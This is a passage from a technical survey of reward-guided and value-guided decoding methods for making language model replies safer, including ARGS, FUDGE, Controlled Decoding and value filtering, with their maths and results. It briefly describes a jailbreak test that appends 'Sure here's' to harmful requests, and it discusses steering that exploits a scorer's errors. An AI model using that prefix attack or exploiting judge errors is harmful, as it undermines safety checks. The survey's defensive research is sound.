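The base model assigns "giving" a higher probability, but ARGS picks "talking" because its advantage in reward (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05) outweighs its disadvantage in log-probability (0.51). This choice is sound only if the reward for the unfinished text "You could start by giving" is meaningful, and that sentence could go on to offer the dog a chew toy or a sedative. ARGS also never goes back to change a token.

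Khanov and colleagues also describe a version that samples. At a temperature of 1, it draws each candidate with probability proportional to p × e^(w × r). The exact sampling rule from the first section uses p × V. Apart from the restriction to k candidates, the two rules would match if w × r equalled the logarithm of V plus a constant shared by all the candidates. Even then, the greedy version would not match the target distribution. Given the choice between sentences A and B in the first section, it would always open with A, while the target distribution opens with A 71.6% of the time.

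### The 2024 results

The main test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between pairs of replies, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model was a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, and the reward model picked the preferred reply in 74.58% of validation pairs. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over always writing the most likely token. GPT-4 rated ARGS's replies as at least as good as that baseline's on 64.33% of 300 prompts. The figure was 55.33% against nucleus sampling, a common way of drawing tokens at random.

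On a second dataset, ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98. A model trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model reached 5.88, so steering alone did about as well as training.

We can learn little about harm from these numbers. The average reward comes from the same reward model that steered the text, so some gain is almost guaranteed. GPT-4's grade combines harmlessness with helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and insight. Khanov and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two conversations, one about Christmas lights and one about job interviews.

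They also found that the average reward rose with w up to a point, then fell. Giving more weight to a good forecast of the final reward would be unlikely to lower that reward. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term rewards.

### Why a good judge of responses can be a poor judge of prefixes

A reward model learns from pairs of finished responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts r to make the observed preferences likely, using only the scores of finished responses.

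Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that these scores for unfinished responses can therefore take any value. They write the reward of a response as a sum of contributions from its tokens, so that a prefix's reward is the running total. The training data constrain only the totals for finished responses, which can be divided among the tokens in many ways. In the extreme case, the last token contributes the whole reward and every other token contributes zero. Such a model could rank finished responses perfectly, but it would give ARGS no guidance until the last token, when any harmful instructions would already have been written.

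The theorem describes what the training loss permits, which may differ from what real networks do. A network uses the same parameters at every position and learns from responses of many lengths, so it might score a truncated response sensibly, but we need measurements to find out.

In a small test, Rashid and colleagues truncated pairs of summaries and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the full-length pairs but only 43% to 50% of the truncated ones. There were only about ten pairs at each length, so the difference could easily be chance.

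Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, cut the paired responses in HH-RLHF to the same length and found that reward models scored the preferred one higher in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested reward models built on seven base models. These models scored the preferred response higher 83.9% to 93.5% of the time when it was finished, but only 48% to 60% of the time from the first half.

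Nikulkov's next experiment is strong evidence that accuracy on half a response is low because standard training leaves available information out of the intermediate scores, rather than because the first half contains little of it. He trained reward models on the same data with two extra loss terms, which pull the score at each token towards the final score and towards the next token's score. For the largest model, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss of accuracy on finished responses. The improvement was much smaller for some small models (from 52.3% to 57.6% in one case). Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the models can't reach this accuracy by recognising dangerous prompts, which was the main doubt about the SingProbe rollout test.

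Even 88.9% may overstate how well such a model would choose tokens, because two half-finished responses can differ in hundreds of words, while ARGS compares prefixes that differ only in the last token.

### Training on partial responses

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model directly on prefixes. Their method, PARGS, cuts both responses in a pair to the same length and assumes that the beginning of the preferred response is also preferred. This assumption can be wrong for a single pair, since the better response may well have the worse opening. But the same opening can occur in many pairs, and its score reflects the balance of wins and losses. They show that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, σ(r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2)) equals the probability that a response starting with prefix 1 beats one starting with prefix 2.

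That is a forecast, but it differs from a value in two ways that matter for safety. First, the continuations come from the preference dataset, not from the base model that the program is steering. Second, the label shows only which of two responses was preferred, so if both are harmful, the less harmful one is preferred and raises the score of its opening.

PARGS chooses tokens with the rule

π(a | prefix) ∝ p(a | prefix) × e^(β × r(prefix + a))

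where β plays the role of w. Rashid and colleagues wanted to know how this relates to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes a model's weights to raise the reward while keeping it close to the base model. For text of exactly i tokens, the ideal result of RLHF is the distribution

qᵢ(text) = p(text) × e^(β × r(text)) / Zᵢ

The proof takes two steps. First, divide the PARGS rule by e^(β × r(prefix)). This changes nothing, because the prefix is the same for every candidate. Then multiply the top and bottom by p(prefix), which gives

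π(a | prefix) ∝ qᵢ(prefix + a) / qᵢ₋₁(prefix)

qᵢ and qᵢ₋₁ generally describe different distributions over text. If they described the same one, this ratio would be its next-token probability, and PARGS would sample from it exactly. For that, adding up qᵢ over all possible last tokens would have to give qᵢ₋₁, which happens only if the average of e^(β × r) over the next tokens equals e^(β × r) at the prefix, up to a constant shared by all prefixes of that length. This is the averaging property of values from the first section. Training on preference pairs doesn't enforce it, so PARGS is biased even with unlimited data. Rashid and colleagues accept this bias because computing the exact probabilities would mean summing over exponentially many continuations.

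One evaluation compared PARGS with ARGS and Controlled Decoding, which trains its scorer on rollouts from the base model. A separate reward model graded 100 responses per task.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
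| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 finished responses | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Partial-response training clearly helps with summaries. Only the dialogue task concerns harm, and the two greedy methods tie on it. Sampling does slightly better than ARGS there, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Picking the best of ten finished responses beats every token-level method on the dialogue task by more than one point, much more than the gap between any two of those methods.

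Xie and colleagues found that training on truncated pairs alone made ARGS worse. On HH-RLHF, its average reward fell from 2.51 to 2.37 with a 3-billion-parameter base model and from 2.72 to 2.62 with an 8-billion-parameter one. They also show a scrambled eggs recipe that degenerates into "Stir stir stir". Their method filters the truncated pairs with a second reward model, trained on full responses. It discards pairs in which this model scores the losing prefix higher and gives more weight to pairs on which the model is confident. With the filter, ARGS's average reward rose to 2.60 with the smaller base model and 2.85 with the larger one.

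This filter has a serious drawback for delayed harm. If a harmful response opens more pleasantly than the safe response preferred over it, the second reward model will probably score the harmful opening higher, so the filter discards the pair. Such pairs could have taught the scorer not to score an opening highly just because it is pleasant.

### Scoring a prefix by its best completion

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, rejected altogether the use of average rewards to score prefixes, including the average behind PARGS. In their example, the base model can complete one prefix in two equally likely ways, with rewards of 6 and −6. Its completion of another prefix always has a reward of 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a score based on averages favours the second prefix, although the best response starts with the first.

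They propose to give each prefix the reward of its best possible completion. Searching all completions is impossible, but the score has to obey a simple rule:

V(prefix) = max over next tokens a of V(prefix + a)

Their method, FaRMA, alternates between two kinds of training. One uses ordinary preference pairs of finished responses, and the other penalises the squared difference between the two sides of this rule. The network also outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary at once, so each step needs one call to the reward model instead of k.

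By the theorem, every prefix of the highest-reward response scores at least as high as any other prefix, of any length. The theorem assumes unlimited training data and a network flexible enough to represent the scores, and its proof also assumes that the rule holds exactly. In practice, Rashid and colleagues enforce the rule only on prefixes of preferred responses, not rejected ones. Estimating the maximum is also risky, because the highest of tens of thousands of noisy token scores is likely to be one that the network has overestimated.

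Best-completion scores have a more basic problem for safety. Suppose the response with reward −6 is harmful, and a third prefix leads to it 95% of the time.

| Prefix | Completions by the base model | Average | Best | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 (50%), −6 (50%) | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| Second | 4 (always) | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Third | 6 (5%), −6 (95%) | −5.4 | 6 | 95% |

The first and third prefixes have the same best-completion score, which ranks both above the prefix that is always safe. The average score ranks the prefixes in order of risk.

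With a judge that only labels responses safe or harmful, the best-completion score gives no advance warning of harm. It becomes the best reachable label described in the first section, which is 1 for almost any harmless prefix. An exact best-completion score would then behave like a perfect onset detector. In the reply that gradually reveals where a woman can be found, it would stay at 1 while the text gave her employer, her gym and her training evenings.

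The argument for scoring a prefix by its best completion is that the program keeps steering, so if it reaches the third prefix and recognises the good branch, it can take it. With accurate scores and β = 0.5, the sampling rule would choose the good branch about 95% of the time, but if the scores don't distinguish the branches, it would choose the harmful one 95% of the time. A best-completion score therefore suits a program that will steer well at every later step. An average under the base model assumes no further steering, so it is too pessimistic for a good program but much safer for one that may miss the crucial token.

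Rashid and colleagues also object that a score meant to improve the base model shouldn't depend on that model. The objection makes sense if the aim is to maximize reward. But the target distribution is the base model's distribution reweighted by the judge, so its exact next-token probabilities depend on how the base model would continue.

In their tests on HH-RLHF dialogue, FaRMA earned an average reward of 1.80, compared with 1.63 for PARGS, 1.41 for ARGS and 1.24 for Controlled Decoding. With 50 prompts and standard errors of up to 0.18, only the larger gaps are good evidence of a real difference. The tests did not measure how often the responses were harmful.

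### Where greedy decoding is good enough

ARGS is practical because it needs no new training if a suitable reward model already exists, and the same reward model can guide different base models. A scorer trained on one model's rollouts has to be retrained when the base model changes.

It is less certain that ARGS adds little computing time. The original tests used a 2.7-billion-parameter base model and a much smaller reward model, and ARGS took 1.9 times as long as unguided writing. In the FaRMA tests, the reward model for summaries was as large as the base model, and ARGS took 32 minutes, compared with 5 for FaRMA and 2 for unguided writing. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, found that on dialogue, ARGS took slightly longer than writing 64 complete responses and picking the best.

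Greedy decoding should work best where harm appears immediately, because the reward model then only has to recognise text that is already bad. Xie and colleagues tested this with AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, adding "Sure here's" after each one to push the model into complying. ARGS reduced the share of successful attacks from 58.4% to 52.1% on a 1-billion-parameter model and from 48.6% to 44.2% on a 3-billion-parameter one. Their filtered partial-response training reduced it slightly further, to 50.3% and 42.8%. Choosing the best of 16 finished responses with an ordinary reward model reduced it most, to 45.8% and 38.9%.

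A method that chooses between longer pieces of text gives better evidence for choosing greedily. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) samples several candidates for each block of tokens and keeps the one with the highest reward. On two harmlessness datasets, using more of a fixed sampling budget on the first blocks worked better than spreading it evenly, and saving more for later blocks worked worst. With Llama-3.1-8B on one of these datasets, GPT-4.1 preferred the steered response to the base model's 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the best of 30 finished responses. The reward model's scores on partial text were evidently good enough to be useful. Concentrating on the first blocks suits prompts such as "What's the best way to hack someone's personal computer?", where the opening usually determines whether the model will help, but it doesn't protect against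 a response that opens well and turns harmful in its last paragraph.

None of these experiments tests ARGS on late harm. The closest comparison is arithmetic, where a solution can read smoothly for several steps before a mistake makes the answer wrong. On school maths problems, Xie and colleagues found that ARGS lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 45.5% with the smaller model and from 61.5% to 55.0% with the larger one. Lin and Zhang tested ARGS on difficult multiple-choice questions. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.1% to 51.4% with a stronger reward model, but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3% with a weaker one.

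## FUDGE and Controlled Decoding: training a scorer to predict the final verdict

ARGS scores unfinished text with a reward model trained only on finished responses. An alternative is to train a scorer on prefixes to predict the verdict on the finished text. *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) did this with a classifier much smaller than the base model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treated the task as reinforcement learning and added a second way to train the scorer.

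### One label for every prefix

FUDGE trains on finished texts labeled for some property, such as formality. For safety, the label would be 1 for safe and 0 for harmful. The method cuts each text after every token and gives each prefix the label of the whole text, so a 100-token response becomes 100 training examples.

Copied labels can mark a harmless opening as unsafe, but they average out if the same opening also begins enough safe replies. Suppose a prefix occurs n times in the training data and m of those responses end safely. A classifier that outputs f for this prefix has a total squared error of

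m(1 − f)² + (n − m)f²

which is smallest at f = m/n. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, has its minimum at the same point. If the base model wrote the responses, m/n approaches the prefix's value as n grows. Copying labels becomes a mistake when there are too few responses for the labels to average out, or when somebody else wrote them.

To choose a token, FUDGE takes the base model's 200 most likely tokens and runs the classifier on the prefix plus each one. It multiplies each token's base-model probability by the classifier's probability of a safe ending, rescales the products to add up to one, and draws a token. In the earlier example, the base model continued "You could start by" with "giving" (0.50), "talking" (0.30) or "moving" (0.20). If the classifier gives these a 0.60, 0.95 and 0.30 chance of a safe ending, the products are 0.300, 0.285 and 0.060. FUDGE then chooses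 "giving" 46.5% of the time, "talking" 44.2% and "moving" 9.3%.

### Why multiplying is exact

The chance that the next token is a and the response ends safely can be written in two ways:

p(a | prefix) × V(prefix + a) = V(prefix) × P(a | prefix, safe ending)

On the left, the base model writes a and then finishes safely. On the right, it finishes safely, and a is the next token in the share P of those safe responses. Dividing by V(prefix) gives

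P(a | prefix, safe ending) = p(a | prefix) × V(prefix + a) / V(prefix)

This is Bayes' rule and also the exact sampling rule from the first section, whose step probabilities multiply to give the target distribution. The program doesn't have to compute V(prefix), because it is the same for every candidate and cancels in the rescaling. FUDGE would therefore sample exactly from the target distribution if the classifier were perfect and the candidates included the whole vocabulary.

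Yang and Klein write that real outputs can still lack the desired property because the classifier is only approximate and the program ignores all but 200 tokens. They add that users can strengthen the steering by multiplying the classifier's outputs by a constant, but the result no longer follows Bayes' rule.

None of their experiments concerns harm, but the one on poetry is the most relevant because the verdict depends on the last word. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, the model had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. For a line ending in "fear", FUDGE produced "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Putting "clear" straight after "That's" would have rhymed, but two syllables too early. Adding "pretty" first put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. On 154 first lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, 44% of FUDGE's completions met all three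 conditions, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the unsteered one.

### Controlled Decoding's two losses

Controlled Decoding uses a prefix scorer, which estimates the expected final reward r if the base model continues from the prefix. This expected reward is the value in the general sense. Mudgal and colleagues compare two ways of training the scorer.

The first is FUDGE's, with a reward in place of the label. For every prefix of a response y, the loss is

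(V(prefix) − r(y))²

The second compares each estimate with the estimates one token later:

(V(prefix) − Σ p(a | prefix) × V(prefix + a))²

where the sum runs over all next tokens a. At the end of the response, the reward replaces the sum. The difference inside the brackets is the Bellman error, and it is zero everywhere when the scorer has exact values, by the averaging property. During each update, training treats the sum as a fixed target and adjusts only V(prefix).

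The final-label loss is unbiased only if the base model generated the responses. The next-step loss can use responses from any source, because the probabilities in its sum always come from the base model. But the base model has to run during training to compute them.

For choosing tokens, Mudgal and colleagues maximise the expected rise in value at each step, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model's next-token probabilities. The solution is

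π(a | prefix) ∝ p(a | prefix) × e^(λ × V(prefix + a))

where λ sets the strength. This is optimal for a single step, but it doesn't sample from the softer target in the first section, where a safe response has weight e^λ and a harmful one has weight 1. As Zhao and colleagues set out, the exact step weight for such a target is the average of the final weights, here 1 − V + V × e^λ. Controlled Decoding averages the reward first and then takes the exponential.

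The gap is small for gentle steering and very large for strong steering. Sentences A and B about the barking dog have base probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.60 and 0.95. If each sentence is one step and λ = 2, the exact rule opens with A 73% of the time and Controlled Decoding 67%. With λ = 10, the figures are 72% and 11%. This bias toward B makes the text safer if the values are exact, but the exponential magnifies any error in them. Suppose 2% of the base model's responses open with a disclaimer and are no safer than the rest, but the scorer gives them 0.95 instead of the correct 0.67. FUDGE's rule would raise their share to 2.8%, and Controlled Decoding with λ = 10 would raise it to 25%.

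### Noise in final labels

A final label is 0 or 1, even when the value it estimates is 0.67. The variance of the label around a value V is V(1 − V), which is largest at 0.5 and zero once the outcome is certain. Averaged over the base model's responses, this variance never rises as the text gets longer. In the dog example, it is 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.221 at the prompt, 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.0475 = 0.202 after the first sentence, and zero at the end.

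The labels are therefore noisiest early in the response, where the differences between candidate tokens also tend to be smallest. Suppose two candidates for an early token have values of 0.67 and 0.68. We would need about 17,700 labelled responses continuing from each candidate to make that gap twice its standard error. A neural network needs fewer because it also learns from similar prefixes. But the 300 prefixes of a 300-token response all share one label, so they don't count as 300 independent observations.

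Next-step targets avoid most of this noise. The sum covers every possible next token, weighted by its exact probability, so the target doesn't depend on which token the response contains. The only remaining randomness comes from the choice of training responses and the rewards at their ends. But the target is itself an estimate, and any error in it becomes part of the target for the step before.

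### A late harm passing back

The reply that reveals where a woman can be found shows how next-step training works on delayed harm. The reply's risk of ending harmfully, which is one minus the value, was 0.10 after it named her employer, 0.25 after her gym, 0.70 after her training evenings and 1.00 after her walk home. If a reply that leaves out the next fact always ends safely, the base model must add the gym with probability 0.40 (0.10 / 0.25), the evenings with 0.36 (0.25 / 0.70) and the walk home with 0.70.

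The scorer starts with a risk of zero for every prefix. Each training sweep updates all the risk estimates at once, using the previous sweep's values.

| Text so far | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 | Final estimate if each step loses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Employer, gym and evenings | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Employer and gym | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
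| Employer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Each sweep moves the signal back one step. After the first sweep, the scorer detects harm only once the text contains it, much like the onset detectors in the second section. By the fourth sweep, the estimates are exact.

In the last column, the network always learns a risk 10% below its target. The shortfall compounds, so the estimate for the first fact is 34% too low. In real text each step is one token, so the risk of a harm 200 tokens away has to pass back through 200 steps. If each step lost 1%, only about 13% of the risk would reach the beginning. Random errors partly cancel when the sum averages over many next tokens, but consistent underestimates don't.

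The scorer learns the risk of the first fact directly from the final labels. Of 1,000 base-model replies that begin with the employer, about 100 end harmfully, so the average label gives a risk of 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.01. A network that learned 10% too little would underestimate this risk by 10%, but the error would not compound. With only 20 such replies, there is a 12% chance that none ends harmfully and the opening looks perfectly safe.

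The two losses work well together. Mudgal and colleagues suggest training on final labels first, which gives every prefix a rough estimate at once, and then switching to next-step targets to reduce the noise. Nikulkov's two extra loss terms for reward models, described in the previous section, combine the same two ideas.

### The 2023 safety experiment

Mudgal and colleagues tested both kinds of training on dialogue safety. The base model, a small Google model called PaLM 2-XXS, wrote replies to Reddit conversations. They trained two reward models on the safety preferences in Anthropic's HH data. They used the smaller one's rewards to train the scorers and kept the larger one for evaluation, so that the steering could not exploit the evaluator's particular weaknesses.

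Steering token by token made replies only a little safer than the base model's. Using the same scorers to choose among 32-token blocks worked much better, and picking the best of several finished responses worked best.

Average safety scores show part of what went wrong. The base model's average is 1, and each average is over 1,000 responses.

| Strength | Final labels, training judge | Next-step, training judge | Final labels, independent judge | Next-step, independent judge |
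|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.034 | 1.066 | 0.981 | 0.948 |
| 0.15 | 0.965 | 1.002 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| 0.20 | 1.034 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 1.023 |

Mudgal and colleagues tried ten steered settings, and nine scored below the base model under the independent judge. Many of the differences are small and follow no clear pattern, so chance may explain them. The drop was much larger at the strongest setting, 2.00, where the average fell to 0.836 with final labels and 0.731 with next-step targets. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to overoptimisation, in which steering raises the score by exploiting the scorer's errors, and they warn that methods meant to improve safety can reduce it.

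More basically, the scorers judged even finished replies poorly. On 500 pairs of finished replies, the reward model that supplied the training signal picked the safer one 69.6% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the scorer trained on final labels and 58.8% for the next-step scorer. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between the two scorers could easily be chance. A finished reply leaves nothing to forecast, so a well-trained scorer should have matched the reward model. Because these scorers fell short, the experiment is a poor test of whether a good scorer could anticipate harm that appears late in a reply.

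Controlled Decoding did somewhat better a year later in Rashid and colleagues' dialogue test, where it beat unsteered writing but not ARGS.

### Which loss works better

Next-step targets had a clearer advantage in another of Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, where the reward depended only on the length of the reply. The next-step scorer's predictions of the finished reply's length were much closer to the true length than the final-label scorer's, which were noisier. Length can be measured exactly, whereas the safety rewards came from a model that was wrong on three pairs in ten.

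Zhao and colleagues compared the losses on text that a classifier rated for toxicity, but steered towards toxic text. A 33-million-parameter model continued "Once upon a time, there was a", and the target distribution weighted stories in proportion to their probability of being toxic. They measured the KL divergence between the steered model and this target in both directions, because one direction mainly penalises the model for producing text that is rare under the target and the other for missing text that the target contains. Training with final labels gave divergences of 3.24 and 2.00, while next-step targets gave 1.52 and 1.42. A contrastive method, which compares samples from the target with samples from the current approximation, gave 1.11 and 1.07.

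On a second task, steering towards one-star product reviews, final labels and next-step targets worked about equally well (1.01 and 0.77 against 0.94 and 0.81). Bad reviews are probably much more common in the base model's output than toxic children's stories, and final labels give little information about an outcome that rarely occurs. The next-step loss in this comparison also differs from Controlled Decoding's because it compares logarithms of the estimates. Confusing a probability of 0.001 with 0.01 is a large error on that scale, while the squared difference between the probabilities themselves is negligible.

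### The steered model finishes the text

Both losses train the scorer to predict the final verdict if the base model writes the rest of the text, but the steering program intervenes again after the next token. A prefix's score therefore depends on how the text is completed, and Hariri and colleagues make this explicit by including the completion method in the score's definition.

The mismatch causes no error in FUDGE when the values are exact. Bayes' rule uses the base model's value, so the sampling is exact even though the steered model writes the text. But that value is the base model's chance of finishing safely, not the steered model's. After sentence A, it is 0.60, yet exact steering from that point would always end safely. Cutting off the response because 0.60 seemed too low would discard a reply that was going to be safe.

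Steering changes which prefixes the scorer has to rate. It favours text that the scorer rates highly, and an imperfect scorer overrates some of that text, such as the disclaimers in the earlier example. If disclaimers appeared in 2% of the scorer's training responses but 25% of the steered ones, any mistake in predicting how they continue would matter far more than it did in training.

One possible remedy is to add steered responses to the training data, which affects the two losses differently. With final labels, the scorer would start to learn how often the steered model ends safely, whereas Bayes' rule needs that rate for the base model. Next-step training can use the steered prefixes without changing what the scorer learns to estimate, because the base model still supplies the probabilities. Final labels stay unbiased if the base model finishes the steered prefixes, but this requires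 new rollouts and new verdicts.

### Rare late harms

Even when the right model finishes the text, a scorer can learn to predict late harm only from responses that contain it. Suppose 1% of a base model's responses to ordinary prompts are harmful. In the set of unsafe responses that Kavumba and colleagues used, 9% turned harmful after the first sentence. At those rates, 100,000 sampled responses would include about 90 with later harm, spread over many subjects. Scoring all 90 openings as harmless would barely increase the scorer's average loss.

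Zhao and colleagues report that finding exact examples of stories with more than a 99% chance of being toxic can take hundreds of thousands of samples from the base model.

Developers can balance the training set by sampling prompts that provoke more harm or by including extra copies of the harmful responses. Yang and Klein left their labels unbalanced for simplicity and thought that balancing would probably improve the classifier. But balancing also distorts the classifier's probabilities. If harmful responses make up 1% of the base model's output and 50% of the training set, the learned odds of harm are 99 times too high for every prefix. Two candidates with true probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 of leading to a harmless response would get scores of about 0.91 and 0.50. FUDGE should favour the first candidate by less than 1%, but these scores would make it favour that candidate by 82%. Dividing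 the learned odds of harm by 99 corrects the scores.

The poetry experiment avoided the problem by breaking the verdict into parts. FUDGE's training text, 10 million passages from GPT-2, contained essentially no correct couplets. Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence, each of which had plenty of examples, and multiplied their outputs as if the three conditions were independent. Some harms could be divided similarly, but the woman's employer, gym and training evenings are dangerous because they appear together. Multiplying separate predictions would underestimate the risk of all three appearing, because a reply that has given two is more likely to give the third.

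### Low scores and safe pruning

A scorer good enough to shift probabilities may not be good enough to rule out a prefix. Hariri and colleagues (2026), who study reasoning tasks, call a test on a prefix sound if failing it means that every possible completion fails. Only sound tests justify safe pruning, which means dropping prefixes without losing any good response. Learned value and reward models generally don't guarantee soundness.

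Dropping a prefix because of its low value loses every safe response that begins with it, and the program cannot recover those responses from the remaining prefixes. Even an exact value of 0.05 means that one continuation in twenty ends safely, and a prefix estimated at 0.05 may have a true value of 0.60. FUDGE's multiplication only reduces the prefix's probability, so the program can still choose it. A perfect onset detector would be a sound basis for dropping a prefix wherever later text cannot undo the harm.

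## Value-filtered decoding: blocking tokens whose predicted safety is too low

FUDGE and Controlled Decoding adjust the probability of every candidate token at every step, even in responses that would have been harmless anyway. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to avoid changing such responses. It keeps each token the base model samples unless the token's predicted value is below a threshold c, in which case it draws a replacement.

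### One step of the filter

At each step, the program draws one token from the base model. A probe on the base model's hidden states then estimates the value of the prefix with that token added. If the estimate is at least the threshold c, the program keeps the token. Otherwise it draws up to K − 1 more and keeps the first one that passes. If all K fail, it keeps the one with the highest estimate. The main experiments use K = 40.

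Except when the fallback applies, the filter gives zero probability to every token whose predicted safety is below c and scales up the rest to sum to one. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, of all next-token distributions that exclude those tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model's.

The table applies the filter to the earlier prefix "You could start by", with the values from the previous section. The exponential columns use Controlled Decoding's rule, p × e^(λ × V).

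| Next token | Base probability | Value | Filter, c = 0.5 | Exponential, λ = 2 | Exponential, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| giving | 0.50 | 0.60 | 62.5% | 41% | 5% |
| talking | 0.30 | 0.95 | 37.5% | 50% | 95% |
| moving | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0% | 9% | 0.1% |

The filter blocks "moving" but leaves the odds of "giving" to "talking" at five to three, as in the base model, although "giving" is eight times as likely to end in harm. The exponential rule lowers those odds because of the difference in risk. It also changes the odds when both tokens are acceptable. If two tokens have values of 0.99 and 0.94, the rule with λ = 10 raises the odds of the first relative to the second by 65%, while the filter leaves them unchanged.

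The filter doesn't sample from the target distribution either. With c = 0.5, it would open with sentence A about the barking dog 80% of the time, the same as the base model, while the target probability is 71.6%.

As the first section explained, if the values were exact, any positive threshold c would be safe once a first token passed it, and the choice of c would affect only how early the filter starts blocking. In the reply that reveals where a woman can be found, the value is 0.90 after her employer, 0.75 after her gym, 0.30 after her training evenings and 0 after her walk home. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the training evenings, while a threshold of 0.2 blocks only the walk home. The lower threshold would be better because it blocks less and the reply is just as safe.

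A low threshold makes decoding less safe because the values used in practice are estimates. If the probe gave the complete reply 0.25 instead of 0, a threshold of 0.2 would let all of it through.

### Errors near the threshold

An error in the estimate affects the filter only if it moves a token across c. Einbinder and colleagues measure the damage by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than η. Let Z be the base probability of all the tokens that should pass, M₊ the base probability of those within η above the threshold, and M₋ that of tokens within η below it. The worst-case distance between the filter with exact values and the filter with estimates is the larger of

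M₊ / Z and M₋ / (Z − M₊ + M₋)

For the exponential rule, the distance is at most tanh(λη / 2), whatever the values are. With η = 0.08, this bound is 0.08 for λ = 2 and 0.38 for λ = 10.

In the table above, no value lies within 0.08 of the threshold of 0.5, so errors of that size don't change which tokens the filter blocks. But if the threshold c were 0.55, the value for "giving" would be within 0.08 of it. An underestimate could then remove "giving" and leave only "talking", which would give a distance of 0.625, worse than the exponential rule at either strength.

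Such cases may be common in long responses. Most tokens barely change the value, so once a prefix's value is close to c, nearly all its likely continuations are too. A response whose risk grows gradually has to pass through that region, so the filter is most sensitive to errors when it has to block tokens.

Einbinder and colleagues also compare the true values of the tokens that the two rules choose when errors push every estimate towards c. They prove that the filter's tokens have a higher true value on average if two probabilities sum to less than one: the chance that the filter picks a token truly below c, and the chance that the exponential rule picks one truly above it. In simulations with a 50-token vocabulary, the filter did better in every configuration they listed, including one where this condition failed.

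However, the comparison's setup favours the filter. The comparison sets λ so that the exponential rule's average estimate equals c, while the filter requires every token's estimate to be at least c. Even without errors, the filter's average is therefore at least as high, and the filter moves at least as far from the base model to achieve this.

### How often the filter disturbs a safe response

An intervention is needless if the base model's response would have ended safely even though its value fell below c along the way. If the values are exact, the rate of needless interventions has a simple upper limit.

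Suppose a base model writes 1,000 responses to a prompt, each with probability p = 0.9 of being safe, so about 900 are safe and 100 are harmful. Suppose also that the value, which is the probability that an unfinished response will end safely, changes in small steps. The value of every harmful response has to fall to 0, so it passes a threshold of c = 0.5 on the way. Half of all the responses that reach this threshold end safely, so 100 safe responses also reach it, or 11.1% of the 900. At c = 0.2, only a fifth of the responses that reach the threshold end safely, so 25 safe responses reach it, or 2.8%.

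The general proof follows the odds of harm, (1 − V) / V, through the safe responses only. Among these, the next token is a with probability p(a | prefix) × Vₐ / V, where V is the value of the prefix and Vₐ its value once a is added. This is the Bayes' rule result behind FUDGE. The average odds after the next token are then

Σ p(a | prefix) × (Vₐ / V) × (1 − Vₐ) / Vₐ = Σ p(a | prefix) × (1 − Vₐ) / V = (1 − V) / V

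Vₐ cancels in the first step, and the second step uses the averaging property of exact values. So among safe responses, the odds of harm stay the same on average from one token to the next. These odds start at (1 − p) / p, and they are above (1 − c) / c exactly when the value is below c.

A quantity that is never negative and stays constant on average can't often reach a high level. A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and stops on reaching £9 can succeed at most one time in nine, since otherwise he would make money on average. This is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. Dividing the starting odds by the level they must reach gives

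P(value ever below c | safe ending) ≤ c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

For p = 0.9, this gives the same 11.1% at c = 0.5 and 2.8% at c = 0.2. If c is as high as p, the limit is 100%, which is useless.

Over many prompts, the last factor becomes the average of (1 − p) / p over the safe responses. Each prompt's share of the safe responses is proportional to its p, so this average equals the overall ratio of harmful to safe responses. In one experiment on HH-RLHF, 84% of the base model's responses were harmless, so the limit would be 19% for c = 0.5. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of safety prompts, 76% were harmless and the limit would be 32%.

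### Calibrating an imperfect probe

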